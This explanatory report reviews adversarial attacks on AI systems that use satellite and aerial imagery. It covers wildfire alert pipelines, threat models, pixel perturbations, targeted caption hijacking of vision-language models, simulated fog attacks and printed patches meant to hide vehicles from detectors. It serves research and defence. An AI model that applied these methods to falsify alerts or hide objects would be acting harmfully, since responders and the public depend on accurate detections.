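# Adversarial manipulation of AI systems that act on Earth-observation data

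## What do these systems see, and where can it be falsified?

Earth-observation data are measurements of the Earth's surface or atmosphere that satellites, aircraft and drones collect. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems use these data to map land, raise alerts, forecast the weather, choose what a satellite should photograph next and steer drones. Anyone who can falsify such a system's inputs or training data may be able to make it err. An attacker could change the pixels of an image, lay a pattern on the ground, transmit false radio signals or tamper with the training examples.

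Wildfire detection shows how much can depend on the data. On December 3, 2026, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that its Next Generation Fire System had moved from testing to round-the-clock use. The system searches images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can supply a new image of a given fire every minute. Oklahoma officials said it detected 12 fires before other sources did during an outbreak in 2025. More data will come from FireSat, a satellite constellation for detecting and monitoring wildfires. Muon Space launched its first three operational satellites in July 2026 (Lapointe, *These Fire-Spotting Satellites Could Find Wildfires Before They Become Disasters*, 2026).

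NOAA (2026) describes an alert issued during the Morrill Fire in Nebraska on March 12, 2026. The first satellite detection arrived at about 1:40 pm. Watch Duty, a non-profit organisation that checks fire reports and passes them to the public and to responders, had no observer at the scene and no radio traffic to follow. Within 10 minutes, further detections showed heat spreading downwind, which the staff took as confirmation. They alerted the county 13 minutes after the first detection. The fire burned 642,029 acres, more than any other in the state's history. NOAA reports no tampering, but Watch Duty had only satellite data during those 13 minutes, so false data could have caused a false alert or prevented a real one.

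### What an image records

Each pixel of an ordinary colour photograph holds three numbers, for red, green and blue light. A satellite image is also a grid of numbers, but these may measure reflected sunlight, emitted heat or the echo of a radar pulse. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (Imtiaz, Nasr Azadani and Alamdari, 2026) calls each type of measurement a modality.

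Ground resolution is the area that one pixel covers. A pixel in a detailed aerial photograph may cover part of a roof. Most bands of MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites, record a square kilometre per pixel, according to NASA's *Resolution*. The newer VIIRS instrument has fire pixels about 375 metres across (NASA, *VIIRS I-Band 375 m Active Fire Data*), each covering some 14 hectares, or about 20 football pitches. A young fire fills a small part of such a pixel and has no visible shape, so it has to be detected by its heat.

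A multispectral image records several wavelength bands, usually including some the eye cannot see. A hyperspectral image has many more and narrower bands, often hundreds. VIIRS fire detection depends mainly on a mid-infrared band and uses other bands to help separate land, water and cloud. The invisible bands can hold information that a colour picture lacks. NASA's *What is Remote Sensing?* shows a burn scar that stands out in shortwave infrared but cannot be seen in the true-colour image of the same place. A person who checks a model's output against a colour picture may therefore be unable to confirm or refute it.

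Cameras and heat sensors passively record energy from the Sun or the ground. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own pulses and builds an image from their reflections, by day or night and through cloud. The brightness of a SAR image depends little on colour. NASA explains that calm water looks black because it reflects the pulse away from the spacecraft, while rough surfaces look bright because they scatter more of the energy back.

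Satellites also differ greatly in how often they image the same place. Landsat 8 takes fairly detailed images of land but returns only every 16 days, while each of the three VIIRS instruments observes middle latitudes three or four times a day. Geostationary satellites deliver images every few minutes but miss small fires that satellites in lower orbits can detect. Engineers have to trade detail against frequency, and fire services use both geostationary and lower-orbiting satellites.

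Finally, geolocation assigns each measurement coordinates on the Earth. Software calculates them from the time of the measurement, the position of the satellite or aircraft, and the direction in which the sensor pointed. A correct heat reading with the wrong coordinates would send a fire crew to the wrong valley.

### What the models do with it

Four tasks account for most of the research on image models in this field. Classification gives one label, such as "forest" or "airport", to a whole image or a section of it. Object detection finds individual objects, such as ships, aircraft or vehicles, and marks their positions. Segmentation labels every pixel to produce a map, for instance of burnt and unburnt land. Change detection compares images from different dates and has to distinguish real changes on the ground from changes in lighting or in the sensor.

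What an attacker tries to falsify depends on the model's task. The goal might be a false label from a classifier, a missing aircraft from a detector, a shifted flood boundary from a segmentation model or a hidden clearing from a change detector. For models that estimate quantities, such as water depth or crop yield, a modest error may matter only if it pushes the estimate across the threshold at which an authority acts. Imtiaz and colleagues warn that good accuracy on one task or sensor does not guarantee good accuracy on another, and the same caution applies to resistance to attack.

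### From the scene to the alert

NASA's *FIRMS Adds Ultra Real-Time Data from MODIS and VIIRS* describes how satellite data is used to detect wildfires in the continental United States. The satellite measures radiation from the ground and broadcasts the raw data as it passes over. Antennas on the mainland, in Puerto Rico and in Hawaii receive the broadcast and stream it to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Software there merges the streams, removes duplicates, converts the raw data into measurements with known locations and produces a list of active fires for FIRMS, NASA's online fire map. The process takes about 25 seconds for MODIS and 50 seconds for VIIRS, which leaves no time for a person to inspect the data.

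The output is a short record containing latitude, longitude, time, satellite, temperature and a confidence level. In the VIIRS product, daytime confidence is usually low where sun glint may have caused the detection or where the temperature anomaly is under 15 kelvin. It is high where the heat saturates the sensor's pixel. The confidence level describes the strength of the heat signal, not whether the data are genuine, so a forged measurement of a very hot pixel would be assigned high confidence.

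The VIIRS product uses rules that scientists wrote to compare a pixel with its surroundings in several bands. NOAA's newer system adds what the agency calls "AI-enhanced algorithms". This matters to an attacker because a model that learned from examples can also inherit their faults. In the last steps, according to a NOAA release reposted by PreventionWeb, the software locates any new source of heat on a map and sends an alert to an online dashboard. The system also combines detections with independent information, such as official warnings of dangerous fire weather, according to NOAA's *Next Generation Fire System*. Forecasters, dispatchers and groups like Watch Duty then decide what to do.

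An attacker could interfere at any point along this route, but would need something different at each.

| Stage | What an attacker would need to control | Possible effect on a wildfire alert |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects, surfaces or heat sources in the sensor's view | A hidden fire or a false hot spot |
| Sensor | The instrument, its software or the energy that reaches it | Wrong or missing readings |
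| Radio link | A transmitter strong enough to replace or drown out the satellite's signal at the antenna | Invented fires or a gap in the data |
| Processing | A server, account or software component between antenna and model | Altered pixels, times or coordinates |
| Model | The model's code or its learned parameters | Errors under conditions of the attacker's choosing |
| Action | The dashboard, map or message that people rely on | A real alert that nobody receives, or an alert with no image behind it |
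| Training data (side input) | Some of the images or labels that developers use | A model that misses certain fires from its first day in service |

The order of the stages can vary. Some satellites run a model on board, before the radio link, as PhiSat-1 did with its cloud filter.

Research papers often reduce the whole chain to two cases. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack physical if the attacker interferes with the target or the imaging process, and digital if the attacker edits pixel values after capture. The distinction is useful, but "digital" covers both editing a file on one's own computer, which is easy, and editing the same file inside a government processing centre, which requires breaking in first.

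### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Suppose two people want to deceive a fire-alert system. One wants to hide an illegal burn, knows only that the system uses infrared, and can alter only the ground. The other wants to add false fires, has a stolen login at a processing centre, and can rewrite the data. Testing the system against the second attacker would reveal almost nothing about how well it would withstand the first.

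The standard vocabulary comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Among an attacker's goals, they distinguish integrity violations, which make a system give wrong outputs, from availability breakdowns, which deny people timely access to it. A false fire violates integrity, and enough false fires to make the dashboard useless could also disrupt availability. They also list privacy attacks, which extract information from a model rather than mislead it.

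In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's inner workings. A black-box attacker lacks that access but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. Attackers often have partial knowledge, and researchers call these attacks grey-box. White-box tests show how a model performs in the worst case, but they are weak evidence of what real attackers will do. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from phishing detection. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, without mathematical optimisation.

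Keeping a model secret protects it only partly, because attacks can transfer, meaning they can work against a model, sensor or setting other than the one they were made for. An attacker may train a substitute model, build an attack against it and then use that attack on the real target. For satellites, a change of sensor or setting can matter as much as a change of model. An attack might work on an archived summer image but fail on the next pass, under different light.

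What the attacker is able to change, and when, separates three families of attack:

- Evasion happens while a trained model is in use. The attacker alters the input, either in the scene or in the data, so that the model misreads it.
- Data poisoning happens earlier. The attacker corrupts training data so that the trained model misbehaves. One form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the attacker must influence both the training data and a later input.
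- Spoofing means sending false signals or data that a receiver accepts as real. Researchers have done this with falsified fire data, and a drone may record the wrong place if its receiver accepts false GPS signals.

In an evasion attack, the model misreads what is in front of the sensor or in the file. Spoofing forges the data itself, so a model that works correctly may still report a fire that doesn't exist. Making the model more robust would not help against spoofing, because the fault lies in trusting the source. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms around a model to ordinary cybersecurity, so an assessment that follows only their guide could miss attacks on the radio link and the processing centre.

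### Adversarial examples and the meaning of 2/255

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Experiments usually add a limit on the alteration. Xu, Bai and colleagues set out the usual definition for overhead images in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022). Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the model and δ the change to the image. Then x + δ is a bounded adversarial example if

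f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An attack succeeds when the model gives a wrong label and the size of the change, δ, stays within ε. In a targeted attack, the model must give a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. The size of δ can be the number of altered values or the largest change to any single value, among other measures. A limit like 2/255 normally refers to the largest single change, so it caps how much an attack may alter each input value in a test. This limit is called the perturbation budget.

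An 8-bit image stores every value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so they write a change of two steps as 2/255. If that is the limit for each value, a pixel with red 120, green 87 and blue 43 may become 122, 85 and 45, but its red value may not become 123. A change of two steps is less than 0.8% of the full range, and a person comparing the two images would not normally notice it.

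Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. An image of 256 by 256 pixels in three bands holds 196,608 values. A very simple model might multiply each value by either +1 or −1 and add up the results. If every value moves two steps in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 890, but if an attacker chooses each direction so that all the changes push the total the same way, it shifts by 393,216. Deep neural networks are far more complicated, but an attacker with white-box access can calculate which way to move each value to raise the model's error, and the small changes add up in much the same way.

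A budget of 2/255 can represent different changes on different sensors. It is two steps on an 8-bit scale but about 32 on a 12-bit instrument, which distinguishes 4,096 levels. If a data provider spread temperatures from 200 to 400 kelvin over the 8-bit scale, two steps would be about 1.6 kelvin, which is small compared with the 15-kelvin anomaly in the VIIRS confidence levels. Success rates at 2/255 on colour photographs and on thermal images are therefore not directly comparable.

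The budget also assumes that the attacker can alter the data after capture. Mei and colleagues point out that digital perturbations lose their effect in the physical world, because they are faint and cover the entire image, and a camera does not pick them up. Someone with that much access to a fire-alert system might delete the fire from the list instead, and would need an invisible change only if a person or another program was going to check the image. Tests with small budgets are a good way to measure how sensitive a model is, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely an attack is.

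### Four differences from photographs

Vassilev and colleagues count radar, infrared and hyperspectral data as images, and their categories apply to any type of data, so the vocabulary used for photographs also applies here. Whether the findings from photographs also hold is an empirical question, and four features of Earth observation give reasons for doubt.

The most obvious difference between these systems is their distance from the ground. NASA's Aqua satellite flies about 705 km up, and geostationary satellites orbit at 35,786 km. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area of a scene and designed to mislead a model. It might fill much of the frame from a low-flying drone but could disappear inside a single pixel from the VIIRS satellite sensor. To work, a pattern on the ground must still mislead the model after height, viewing angle and the atmosphere have blurred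 it.

When a system also uses bands outside visible light, such as infrared and radar, an attacker on the ground may have to imitate a material's heat or radar echo as well as its colour, which seems difficult. In a digital test, the extra bands give the attacker more numbers to change. Vassilev and colleagues report mixed results for models that combine several types of data: some studies found them more resilient, while others fooled them by attacking all the inputs at once. It is unclear whether infrared and radar make deception harder or only appear to when the test leaves them unaltered.

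Repeated views helped Watch Duty confirm the Morrill Fire within 10 minutes. Comparing observations over time might also catch a single false reading, but it may not expose a persistent attack. A painted surface stays in place and could cause the same error on every pass, and an intruder in a processing centre could falsify a whole series of images.

Because each observation has a known location, software can compare a reported fire with maps, the weather and other satellites' readings for the same spot, which is impossible for a photograph with no known location. But an attacker can falsify coordinates too, and can work out in advance when a sensor will pass overhead because satellites follow predictable orbits. Does knowing the location help the defender more than the attacker?

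## How easily do small changes to pixels fool models of overhead images?

If an attacker has a copy of the model and can edit the image file, small changes to the pixels almost always fool the model. If the attacker has never had access to the model, success rates vary widely with the attack, the images and the model. Both findings come from digital experiments, in which nobody altered anything on the ground or in the air.

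### Why a small aligned change does more than noise

During training, developers use a number called the loss to measure how far a model's output is from the correct answer. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how much the loss would rise if a given pixel value rose slightly. These sensitivities, one for each pixel value, form the gradient g. For a small change δ, the loss rises by approximately

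g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

If no value may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Every term then raises the loss, and the total is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). With random noise of the same size, the total typically has a size of only about ε√(g₁² + … + gₙ²), and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

The attacker gains more from aligning the change when the model is sensitive to more pixel values. The simple model that added up every value of a 256-by-256 colour image was equally sensitive to all of them, so an aligned change had about 443 times the effect of random noise. If only 1% of the values mattered, it would have about 44 times the effect. The formula is accurate only for very small changes, because the gradient shifts as the image does, so stronger attacks recalculate the gradient several times as they alter the image.

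The same arithmetic helps explain why an attack designed on one model can transfer to another that resembles it only slightly. The attacker cannot calculate the unknown model's gradient, but can calculate the gradient of a substitute model. Suppose the signs of the two gradients match for 55% of the pixel values, where chance would give 50%. If all the values matter equally, the attack has only a tenth of its full effect on the unknown model, but that is still 44 times the effect of noise.

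Xu and Ghamisi (2022) argue in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* that the early layers of a neural network preserve much of an image's spatial detail, and that networks with different designs often produce similar features in those layers.

### The benchmarks of 2022 and 2023

According to Xu and Ghamisi, a 2018 study by Czaja and colleagues was the first to mislead classifiers of satellite images with small changes to pixels. Most later work assumed that the attacker knew the model. Xu and Ghamisi instead looked for altered images that would mislead many models, which they called universal adversarial examples. They changed each image so that the early layers of one network, ResNet18, responded to it much as they would to a blend of pictures from different categories. They then tested the altered images on 15 other networks, having used no information about those networks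 to make them.

The experiments used two collections of overhead photographs. UC Merced (UCM) has 2,100 aerial images in 21 land-use classes, at about 30 cm per pixel. AID has 10,000 images from Google Earth in 30 classes. The networks were trained on half of each collection and tested on the other half. The table shows the percentage of test images that ResNet18 and five of the other networks classified correctly.

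| Model | UCM, before → after | AID, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (known to the attacker) | 95.90 → 2.95 | 94.76 → 0.02 |
| DenseNet121 | 97.04 → 17.14 | 95.50 → 10.16 |
| ResNet50 | 96.76 → 25.52 | 92.68 → 6.20 |
| Inception-v3 | 96.28 → 24.86 | 92.98 → 23.48 |
| AlexNet | 90.28 → 30.86 | 89.74 → 18.26 |
| RegNetX-8GF | 97.14 → 40.76 | 96.22 → 19.24 |

The known model did worse than random guessing, which would score about 5% on UCM and 3% on AID. The 15 unknown models were still 17% to 41% accurate on UCM and 6% to 23% accurate on AID. The altered images look much like the originals to a person.

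An attack's success rate on a known model is a poor guide to the danger it poses to other models. An older method, C&W, made ResNet18 misclassify every UCM test image, but the same altered images misled Inception-v3 only 31% of the time. One version of Xu and Ghamisi's attack fooled ResNet18 less often (83%) but Inception-v3 more often (71%).

Xu and Ghamisi also attacked segmentation models, using aerial images of Vaihingen in Germany and satellite images of Zurich. They scored the maps with the mean F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely labelled pixels and has a maximum of 100. On Vaihingen, the score of the known model, which the attack was built on, fell from 82 to 22. The 13 unknown models ended between 15 and 48, with several scoring lower than the known model. On Zurich, the known model's score fell from 80 to 41, and the unknown models ended between 32 and 67. One unknown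 model, SegNet, labelled most of the altered pixels in Vaihingen as low vegetation and most of those in Zurich as buildings. Each test used only five large images, so these results are weaker evidence than the classification results.

In 2023 Mei and colleagues tested 23 classifiers on AID, this time with full access to each model. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, reduced every classifier's accuracy to below 0.05%. For comparison, Xu and Ghamisi's networks had scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered AID images.

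Mei and colleagues also added seven kinds of natural disturbance to the images, including simulated fog, rain and snow. Swin-T, a transformer (a newer design than most of the networks tested), ranked first in all three kinds of weather but outside the top five against PGD and MI-FGSM, two of the stronger attacks. A developer who tests a model only in bad weather therefore won't know how it will respond to an attacker.

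### Vision-language models

The networks in those benchmarks choose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models answer written questions about an image in sentences, and some developers have adapted them to satellite and aerial images. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could control what these models write. For each image, the attacker picked a second image of a different kind of place and tried to make the model describe that one instead. In one example, the captions for an altered picture of a residential area described parking lots and cars.

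Each pixel value could change by up to 16/255, about 6% of its full range. That limit is eight times the 2/255 often used in tests on photographs, though Fu and colleagues describe the changes as visually imperceptible.

The study tested the attack only on unknown models, so it gives no success rates for known ones. The attack altered images to fool several versions of CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text, in the hope that they would also fool the unknown models. The captioning test used 500 pairs of images from UCM and another overhead collection, SIRI-WHU. A language model compared the target model's captions for the altered image and for the attacker's chosen image. A similarity above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, counted as success. Unaltered images never reached that level.

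| Target model | Type | Success on UCM images (%) | Success on SIRI-WHU images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | general, open | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general, open | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | general, open | 73.2 | 80.8 |
| GeoChat | remote sensing | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| TeoChat | remote sensing | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | general, commercial | 50.0 | 70.6 |

GPT-5-mini resisted best, but its apparent resistance depended heavily on the attack. The strongest of the eight earlier methods that Fu and colleagues tried succeeded against it only 29.6% and 39.4% of the time. A low success rate may mean only that nobody has yet tried a good enough attack.

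Specialised training gave little protection. GeoChat and TeoChat did slightly better than the open general models at captioning, but Fu and colleagues found them more vulnerable when choosing scene categories for images from AID.

These figures should be treated with caution because the threshold for success is generous. For GPT-5-mini, the average similarity was 0.50 on UCM images and 0.61 on SIRI-WHU images, so many captions matched the attacker's choice only in part. Some of the "unknown" targets may also have been closely related to the models used to build the attack. Fu and colleagues note that vision-language models typically contain a ready-made image encoder, and CLIP is a common choice. GPT-5-mini is also a small model from 2025, so its results do not show how the largest current models would perform.

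### Simulated fog and cloud

Faint speckles across an image may make a viewer suspect tampering, but haze is normal in satellite pictures. Two groups have therefore disguised their changes as weather. Both generated it with Perlin noise, a computer-graphics technique for making natural-looking textures, and blended it with the original image.

In *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) assumed a black-box attacker who can submit images and read the model's output probabilities. The attacker adds clouds to an image and adjusts them until the label changes. Averaged across eight classifiers, the attack succeeded on 90.72% of UCM images and 94.73% of images from NWPU-RESISC45 (NWPU), a larger collection. A successful attack took an average of 207 submissions for UCM and 149 for NWPU. When the group tested the finished images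 on other models without adjusting them further, average success fell to between 34% and 48% on UCM and between 43% and 70% on NWPU, depending on which model the clouds had been fitted to.

In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) present FogFool, which uses the gradient of a known model to shape fog in an image. Against eight known classifiers, its average success rate was 96.79% on UCM and 99.96% on NWPU. To test transfer, they fitted the fog to three models and tried it on five others. Average success on these unknown models was 51.58% on UCM, ranging from 42% to 59%, and 83.74% on NWPU, ranging from 75% to 91%.

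Zhuang and colleagues say that FogFool transfers much better than ordinary pixel attacks. Their NWPU results support this, since the best conventional method averaged 76.25%. On UCM that method averaged 50.60%, only one point below FogFool, and beat it on three of the five unknown models. Most of FogFool's lead on UCM came from AlexNet, the oldest network in the test.

FogFool has no fixed perturbation budget, and its fog is plainly visible. In the main tests, the fog layer makes up 60% of each pixel's value. Most models kept more than 90% of their normal accuracy under random fog of the same density. Going by the published formula, the optimisation could then move each pixel value by only about 10/255, apart from some smoothing, but adding this much smaller aligned change to the fog overturned nearly all of the models' answers. This agrees with the arithmetic of aligned changes, and it means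 that a model's performance in ordinary fog does not predict its performance in fog that an attacker has computed.

These studies show that an edit can look like weather and still mislead a classifier, which could help the edit get past a human checker. They don't show that anyone could do the same with real fog. A UCM pixel covers about 30 cm, so an attacker would have to shape the air at a scale of metres or less and hold the pattern still until the sensor passed. FogFool's formula also lets the fog vary between a pixel's red, green and blue values without any physical law linking them. Real fog would have moved by the next pass, which matters for change detection and other methods that compare images from different dates.

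The tests leave out a likely obstacle even to digital attacks, which is that the altered images may be recognised as cloudy. Both groups removed NWPU's cloud category so that it would not overlap with their simulated weather. The classifiers therefore could not label an image "cloud", which might have been a reasonable description of some of the altered images. Many working systems also discard cloudy images before analysis, as PhiSat-1 did on board, and neither group tested its images against such a filter.

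The success rates also count harmless and serious errors alike. With FogFool, every model tended to label chaparral, a dense shrubland, as forest. Ma and colleagues found that clouds usually caused baseball diamonds to be labeled as golf courses. A land-use survey might tolerate such mistakes. Forcing a particular false label is harder, although FogFool did so 97.67% of the time on UCM and 99.93% on NWPU when the attacker knew the model. Zhuang and colleagues report no figures for chosen labels on unknown models.

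### Who is in a position to edit the images?

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) doubt that editing image files is a realistic way to do harm. Someone who has broken into the network that runs the model could probably do far more damage in other ways, such as deleting a fire alert.

Hartnett and colleagues also reply to their own objection. One service may collect the images and another may process them, so an attacker could alter the files in transit. This attacker would control the input but have no access to the model, its results or the alerts that follow, and so could not delete the alert instead.

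The reply applies to a company that buys satellite images from a supplier, receives them through another firm's storage service and runs its own model on them. An intruder at the storage firm could alter the images without entering the company's network. The reply applies even better when the person who supplies the image has an interest in the answer. A claimant might send an insurer drone photographs of a damaged field, or a landowner might send pictures to a forest-certification scheme, and both can edit their own files without breaking into anything. Analysts who give a vision-language model pictures from the internet are in a similar position to the insurer, because they don't know who has handled the file.

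Even in these cases, a simpler fraud may be enough. A claimant could send a photograph of someone else's field, and an intruder could replace today's image with last month's. An adversarial example is worth the trouble only if some check on the image would catch these substitutions. It offers no advantage against a digital signature check, which fails if even one pixel has changed.

An attacker in the supply chain usually won't have the company's model, so the relevant success rates are those against unknown models. Even these may overstate how often an attack would succeed, because files often change before they reach the model. When Zhuang and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the altered UCM images, FogFool's success rate against a known ResNet50 fell from 96.62% to 30.1%. They had not designed the attack to survive compression, so an attacker who expected it might do better.

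The reply does not apply to systems in which one organisation controls the whole route from the antenna to the alert, because an intruder there is again in the position Hartnett and colleagues describe. It applies least when the model runs on the satellite itself and receives images straight from the sensor, since an outsider would have to change what the sensor records to mislead the model.

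## Do physical patterns on the ground fool detectors looking from above?

An attacker who cannot access the image file can still change the scene being photographed. In one trial, printed patterns on car roofs sharply lowered a detector's confidence in images taken from 40 metres up. In another, printed patches had no visible effect when photographed from a drone flying mostly at about 120 metres. Both trials used ordinary colour cameras at low altitude, not satellite images.

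*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that printed patches can fool a detector looking from above. The researchers trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, to find cars in aerial photographs, then printed patches meant to hide cars from it. They filmed three of their own cars from a tenth-floor balcony above a side street and from a drone above a car park, with some patches on the car roofs and others on the ground around the cars.

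The negative result comes from Hartnett and colleagues, most of whom worked at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They fixed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route and hired a drone photographer to film it driving around a desert property in California. They ran the footage through four versions of Faster R-CNN, another common detector, and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

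| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | One YOLOv3 car detector | Four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box | White-box and black-box (the team ran all four detectors on every image) |
| Images used to prepare the patches | The same street or car park | Existing image collections, none from the test site |
| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly 400 ft (122 m) |
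| Scenes | Two, with three cars | One, with one Jeep, in 22 video sequences |
| Measure | Confidence with the patch, relative to confidence without it | Inspection of the output for false or missing detections |
| Result | Average confidence fell by 25% to 80% | No frame in which a patch worked |

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report that printed patches lowered a YOLOv3 detector's confidence outdoors, but their evidence comes from the same field trial that Du and colleagues reported earlier. Their table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven values in it match the earlier ones. The numbers of video frames also match, at 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park.

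Woo and Lee add new digital tests and discuss why the best placement on screen was not the best outdoors. On screen, patches around the car cut confidence by 86% on average and a roof patch by 73%. Outdoors, the roof patch cut confidence by 75% for a grey car parked in the sun, compared with 57% for the ground patches. For a white car, the figures were about 72% and 25%. Woo and Lee suggest that a pattern around a car works only if it sits in the right place relative to the car, so a small placement error or a change of viewpoint can spoil it, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two cars, and nobody tested it separately.

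### Lower confidence is not the same as a missed object

A detector like YOLOv3 draws boxes on an image and gives each one an objectness score between 0 and 1, which indicates how strongly the model responds to an object there. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Du and colleagues' main outdoor measure was the objectness score ratio:

OSR = average score with the patch ÷ average score without it.

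The detector gave one car in the side street a score of 0.914 without patches and 0.288 with patches around it, a ratio of 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses the patched car, but at 0.25 it still reports the car. In the car park, the white car's ratio was 0.746. If its normal score was about 0.9, its average score with the patch was about 0.67, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would probably have kept reporting it in many frames.

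Du and colleagues defined a second measure, the normalised detection rate, to count missed cars. It is the share of frames in which the patched car scores above the confidence threshold, divided by the same share for the unpatched car. They plotted it for a range of thresholds because no single threshold suits every user. Lowering the threshold catches more real cars but lets through more false alarms. A patch that only lowers confidence can therefore still do some harm, because the operator may have to accept more false alarms to keep finding the same cars.

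Averages can also hide large differences between targets. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, photographed 18 model aircraft with printed patches and published each one's score, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. With one earlier type of patch, the SSD detector's average confidence was 0.246, but it missed nine aircraft and detected the other nine, one with a score of 0.94. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have missed fifteen.

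Another common measure, mean average precision (mAP), falls when a detector misses real objects or reports false ones, so it can collapse even if no objects are hidden. When Hartnett and colleagues digitally added a large patch to images from a low-flying drone, the mAP of the detector trained on such images fell from 0.71 to 0.02. Its mean average recall, which measures how well it finds the real vehicles, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found most of the vehicles it had found before, but it also reported many that did not exist. Such a patch would be useful for swamping an analyst with false alarms, but not for hiding a truck.

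Woo and Lee's digital results show that the choice of measure can change which patch looks more dangerous. One roof patch cut average confidence by 73% and another by 54%, but the second lowered mAP slightly more. It reduced mAP from 56.2% to 4.1%, while the first reduced it to 6.0%.

### Why do the trials disagree?

The best-supported explanation is that Du and colleagues' patches were tested with the detector, location and camera height they were designed for, while RAND's were not. Du and colleagues designed theirs using 780 images of the street and 500 of the car park. To do the same, an attacker would have to obtain the detector and photograph the site from the right height in advance. RAND's attackers also knew the detectors, but had to rely on images from elsewhere.

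The RAND team ruled out several simpler causes of the failure. When they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the satellite-trained detector reported objects that were not there, so printing had not destroyed the effect. Patches added digitally to the desert footage also worked, so the scenery was not the problem. But when the team attached several patches to the Jeep and photographed it with a phone, the patches did nothing. The camera's height alone therefore cannot explain the failure. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that differences in scale and lighting caused it.

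The team makes a strong case that scale matters. The satellite images behind one of the detectors have pixels 30 cm wide, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents something 48 metres across. The team printed it about 1.2 metres wide, roughly 40 times smaller. In a digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled its effect, and so did resizing the image behind it. The test used one image and doesn't quite reproduce a drone's climb, in which the patch and its surroundings shrink together. One patch that the team had prepared to tolerate changes of scale did no better.

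In Du and colleagues' own results, the effect also seems to weaken with height. They filmed the grey and white cars at both sites, parked in the sun with patches on their roofs. The patches cut the detector's confidence in the white car by about 72% at 40 metres but only 25% at 60 metres. For the grey car, the cut shrank from 75% to 49%. The scene, the camera and the printed pattern also changed, so height may not be the only cause. Still, the trend is consistent with a complete failure of the patches at 122 metres.

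The effect of viewing angle is harder to judge, because neither team varied the angle while holding everything else constant. The balcony camera must have looked down at a slant, and it produced the stronger results, so a slanted view does not defeat a patch prepared for it. RAND's drone trailed a moving Jeep and sometimes swooped towards it, so the angle kept changing.

Glare is a weaker explanation. The desert sun was bright enough to cause reflections on the Jeep, which also kicked up dust and passed behind trees. But in the side street, Du and colleagues filmed parked cars in both sun and shade. The roof patch cut confidence by about 75% in either light for the grey car, and by about 72% in the sun and 80% in the shade for the white car. Desert glare may be worse, but it would have to be much worse to remove the effect entirely.

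The two teams could, to some extent, have seen the same thing and described it differently. The RAND team looked for visible errors and did not report changes in confidence, so they could have overlooked a fall like the white car's in the car park, from about 0.9 to 0.67. But they would almost certainly have noticed falls like those in the side street, where confidence dropped by two-thirds or more.

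The patches also had different purposes. Du and colleagues designed theirs to hide cars, while RAND's were meant to cause errors of any kind and, on screen, mostly produced false detections. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that putting such a patch on the Jeep would not help hide it, since a working patch would mark the spot with several false objects. They put it there so they could film it against many backgrounds. Their trial is therefore good evidence that these patches failed, but weaker evidence about patches designed to hide a vehicle.

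The quality of the detectors matters too, because if a detector often fails to recognise a vehicle anyway, it is hard to tell whether a patch has hidden it. Du and colleagues' detector worked well at both sites before they added any patches, but two of RAND's four were poor. The one without any training on overhead images scored an mAP of 0.00 on its test images. The one trained on satellite images scored 0.05, compared with about 0.22 for a model released by the organisers of the competition that supplied the images. In the desert, the satellite-trained detector labelled the Jeep a haul truck and, in one close view, a building. Hartnett and colleagues argue that many real users will also have to make do with lightly adapted models.

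Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals within the limits of a real printer, a flat vehicle panel and a camera at altitude. They had white-box access to one detector and one segmentation model, and they tested transfer to others. With the camera almost directly overhead, the printed decals had no detectable effect. But the test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the simulations had predicted 12.1%, so the decals may have failed completely or worked as well as predicted.

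### How many pixels does a car fill?

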